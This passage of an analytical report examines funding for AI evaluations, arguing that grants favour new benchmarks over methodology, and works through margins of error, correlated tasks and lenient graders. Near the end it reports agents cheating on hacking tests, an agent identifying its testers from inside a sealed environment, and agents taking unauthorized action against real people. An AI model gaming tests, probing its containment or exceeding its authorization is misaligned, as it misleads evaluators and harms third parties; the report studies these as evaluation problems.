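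| All | 33 (58%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 21 (37%) | 57 |

Of the 36 grants for evaluation work of any kind, 33 paid for new tests.

The first row includes three awards missing from the count by risk area. Good Ventures' *Friedrich Schiller University Jena — Analytical Chemistry Benchmark* lists $828,979 for a test of whether agents can work out the structure of organic molecules. Good Ventures' *ETH Zürich — LLM Adversarial Attacks Benchmark* lists $130,000 for a test of whether agents can devise attacks that beat published defenses. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Minnesota $74,132 for a benchmark of legal tasks. The identifiable grants from the 2023 call now total $21.5 million.

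Some projects may be in the wrong category. Stanford's project on research ideas has "benchmark" in its title, but Longterm Wiki describes it as a large-scale experiment. Boston University's project, which evaluates how well models do machine learning research, could also turn out to be a single study. Without those two, benchmarks would still make up 92% of the identifiable money from the 2023 call. In the AI Safety Fund's row, the Nemesys Insights project is counted as a benchmark, though it is also an uplift study. FAR.AI's project on the "safety-adversary gap" is the only one under methodology research, and it may turn out to be an ordinary test.

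The data are complete for the Systemic Safety Grants and fairly good for the 2023 call. The 23 grants from that call add up to 86% of the $25 million Open Philanthropy announced, or 77% if the announced total left out the four awards dated after the call closed. Only one published grant record names the 2025 call. The AI Safety Fund's row lacks ten of the first 12 grants. The Frontier Model Forum said that round was for "new methods for evaluating" models, but its examples were evaluations, red teaming and benchmarking, so the missing ten could be of either kind. Anthropic published no list of grantees, and the UK institute published none for its bounty. The bounty's terms covered only tests and agent scaffolding, so its awards would fall under new benchmarks or tools.

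Open Philanthropy spent more on methods and access than its rows suggest, because it paid for much of that work outside its two evaluation calls. It gave $10 million for RAND's Canary project, which develops evaluation methods as well as running tests, and $10.9 million to OpenMined for secure enclaves. Together these two grants nearly equal the total of all identifiable grants from the 2023 call. Open Philanthropy also lists $680,000 to Daniel Kang for "research on AI benchmarks", which sounds like methodology research. Kang's $615,000 project on zero-knowledge proofs fits the 2025 evaluations call, but it came from Open Philanthropy's call on AI governance, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits*.

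The funder's open competition in 2023 produced benchmarks, while its largest grants for methods and access went to two established organizations.

### Why open calls produce benchmarks

Benchmarks had a 100% share in Open Philanthropy's 2023 call because the call was for benchmarks. The preference for benchmarks also has other causes, which would apply to a call with looser rules.

When a benchmark grant ends, the funder can easily check whether the tasks, the agent's working environment and the scoring procedure all exist. Methods research is harder to judge. A team studying how much prompting affects scores may find that the effect differs for every model, which is useful to know but looks like a failed project.

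It is also easier to see who uses a benchmark than who uses a method. Coefficient Giving noted in its 2025 call that government institutes had tested new models on Cybench and LAB-Bench, and that testers had privately used other funded tasks. If a tester adopts a better way of calculating uncertainty, the only public record may be a line in an appendix. Researchers also have an incentive to build benchmarks, because papers that report a score on a benchmark cite the people who built it.

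Applicants followed these incentives. A week before the 2025 deadline, Open Philanthropy had plenty of strong benchmark proposals but too few on methods. In November 2023, it had steered people toward its benchmark call rather than the companion call, where it expected to reject more proposals.

Some methodology research may also be too cheap to fit a large call. For example, a study of how scores on a 40-task benchmark depend on the computing budget would take 8,000 runs if it tested four models at five budgets, with ten attempts per task. At $6 a run, the average for the leading model in the first tests of *TheAgentCompany*, the runs would cost $48,000. Salaries and larger computing budgets would add to that, but the total could easily stay under the 2025 call's $200,000 minimum.

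Grants to improve existing tests are smaller still. Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $37,000 to improve benchmarks and Epoch AI $70,000 to improve FrontierMath. Together, those two grants equal half of one percent of the identifiable money it spent on new tests through the 2023 call.

### How much a small benchmark can show

Funders who pay for tests but not for methods get scores that are hard to compare, partly because tests with few tasks have large margins of error. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a score of 50%, that is about 15 percentage points either way with 40 tasks and about 22 with 20 tasks.

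The margin of error on the difference between two models' scores is wider than the margin on one score, because both scores are uncertain. If the errors are unrelated, it is about 1.4 times as wide.

| Tasks | Margin on one score of 50% | Margin on the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | ±31 points |
| 40 | ±15 points | ±22 points |
| 175 | ±7 points | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±7 points |

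Two equally capable models can easily finish 10 points apart by chance on a 40-task benchmark. Even on the 175 tasks of *TheAgentCompany*, a gap of that size is close to the limit of what chance could plausibly produce.

Testers can compare two models better task by task, since both attempt the same tasks. In the American institute's tests of late 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved 18 of Cybench's 40 tasks and the best older model solved 14, a 10-point gap. Because o1 solved everything the other models had solved, the comparison depends on the four tasks that o1 solved and the best older model didn't. If the two models were equally able, chance would give all four to the same model one time in eight. Researchers usually require a probability of one in 20 or less before they rule out chance. To meet that threshold, o1 would have had to solve six tasks that the older model didn't, a 15-point lead, while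 still solving every task that the older model did.

All these figures assume that the tasks are independent, meaning that once the model's overall ability is known, success on one task doesn't help predict success on another. Tasks in real benchmarks often aren't independent. Cybench took its tasks from four competitions, and a model that has learned one organizer's style of puzzle may do well on several of that organizer's tasks. Suppose 40 tasks came in four groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between the results within each group. The variance of the score would grow by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. The score would be about as precise as one from 14 independent tasks, and the margin would rise from 15 points to 26.

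Statisticians have standard tools for grouped data, but AI testers have been slow to use them. *Evals projects I'd like to see*, the Open Philanthropy officer's 2025 post, compared current testing to "model whispering" and called for work extending the statistical practice for question sets to agent tests. In May 2025, the UK's AISI released HiBayES, a statistical framework for evaluations whose results are nested in groups.

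### What methodology research found, and who acted on it

AISI's own staff produced much of the relevant methodology research of 2025 and 2026. AISI tests models constantly, so it benefits directly from better methods.

Some research concerns test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. Testers usually cap it by limiting an agent's steps or its tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. In early 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular reported that recent models completed more hacking tasks with larger token budgets, and that evaluators need large budgets to understand what these models can do. In a second study, published around the start of July, AISI found that raising the cap also changes how fast the best models appear to be improving.

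Suppose an older model solves 30% of tasks on a small computing budget and 35% on a large one, while a newer model solves 40% and 65%. Measured progress would be 10 percentage points on the small budget and 30 on the large one. Comparisons between countries or companies have the same weakness. In July 2026 AISI estimated that two open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If closed models gain more from extra computing, a bigger budget would widen that gap.

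The best-documented case of a step limit distorting a published score is o1-preview's result on Cybench, which rose from 10% with 15 steps to 25.8% with 100 steps and some bug fixes. That increase is as large as the margin of error on 40 tasks.

In mid-2025 AISI also published a framework for estimating how reliable an AI grader is while using its marks to answer the main question. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct answers but also 20% of wrong ones. A model that gets 40% right will score 48%, and a model that gets 10% right will score 27%. Both look better than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 21. A tester who knows the grader's two rates, from comparing its marks with those of experts, can correct the scores. For the first model, (48 − 20) / (90 − 20) gives 40%.

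An agent sometimes scores on a test without doing the task. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in every one of its evaluations of hacking ability. Margins of error don't account for this, because an agent that finds a shortcut to the flag gets the same score as one that breaks in. Someone has to read the transcripts to catch the cheating, and they are very long for modern agents, so AISI has released software called Inspect Scout and Transect to help.

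Evaluators have only partly changed their practice. The American institute raised the step limit in 2024, before either of AISI's studies of computing budgets. Four months after recommending large budgets in the first study, AISI still described capped budgets as standard. It has made several of its findings easier to adopt by building them into software. For example, its optstop tool repeats a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough, which uses the computing budget more efficiently. Companies have less reason to adopt such tools, and McCaslin and colleagues found in 2025 that companies often left basic details of their tests out of their reports.

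In April 2026 AISI described a study in which it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its operators was. Later that year, AI agents in a routine AISI hacking test took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. On 1 October AISI described security changes it had recently made to its tests. The April study may have prompted some of these changes, but the incident seems to have had more effect.

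### The case for building more tests

Defenders of the benchmark grants can point out that hard new tests gave governments and companies information they could use, and that it is difficult to name a methods paper that did as much by itself. Cybench and LAB-Bench were in use within months of their release. Better statistics on old puzzles would not have revealed the progress that AISI later found with harder tests. By March 2026 it had run seven models through two simulated networks of its own, in which an agent has to carry out a long sequence of attacks. Within weeks it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly on such attacks, and soon afterwards that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of them from start to finish.

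Evaluators also learn methods by building and running tests. Anthropic learned its ten principles through trial and error, and the American institute discovered how badly a 15-step limit understated o1-preview's performance by rerunning another group's benchmark. Methods research also needs hard tests, because a researcher cannot study how extra computing affects a model's score if the model already solves every task. If the field had spent its money on methods in 2023, it would have had to try them out on tests that models were about to saturate.

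These are good arguments for having funded benchmarks first, but weaker ones for continuing to spend the same share on them, because models exhausted Cybench in about 18 months. If a benchmark costs $3 million and lasts that long, replacing it each time costs $2 million a year for one field and $8 million a year for the four kinds of ability in the 2025 call. Good Ventures paid $3.39 million for the Berkeley hacking benchmark, a three-year project, which is twice as long as Cybench stayed useful.

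Some methods also become outdated. In experiments with GPT-4, further training helped much more than better agent software did, but this result did not predict o1-preview's behavior. Researchers may need to repeat elicitation studies for each generation of models. Statistical methods last longer. The corrections for lenient graders and related tasks will work on future tests, and they cost little to develop.

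Funders can support both kinds of work at once by attaching methods requirements to benchmark grants. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call did this in part through its rules on private questions and documentation. It also invited separate proposals for uncontaminated versions of leading benchmarks and for bounties that would pay anyone who beat a company's reported score. Such a bounty checks the company's elicitation cheaply, since the funder pays only if the company's score was too low.

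Reserving a fixed share of funding for repeated runs, error estimates and repairs to existing tests would be simpler still. If Open Philanthropy had reserved 5% of the money that can be traced to its 2023 call, this work would have received about $1.1 million, ten times what Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio and Epoch AI to improve tests they had already built.
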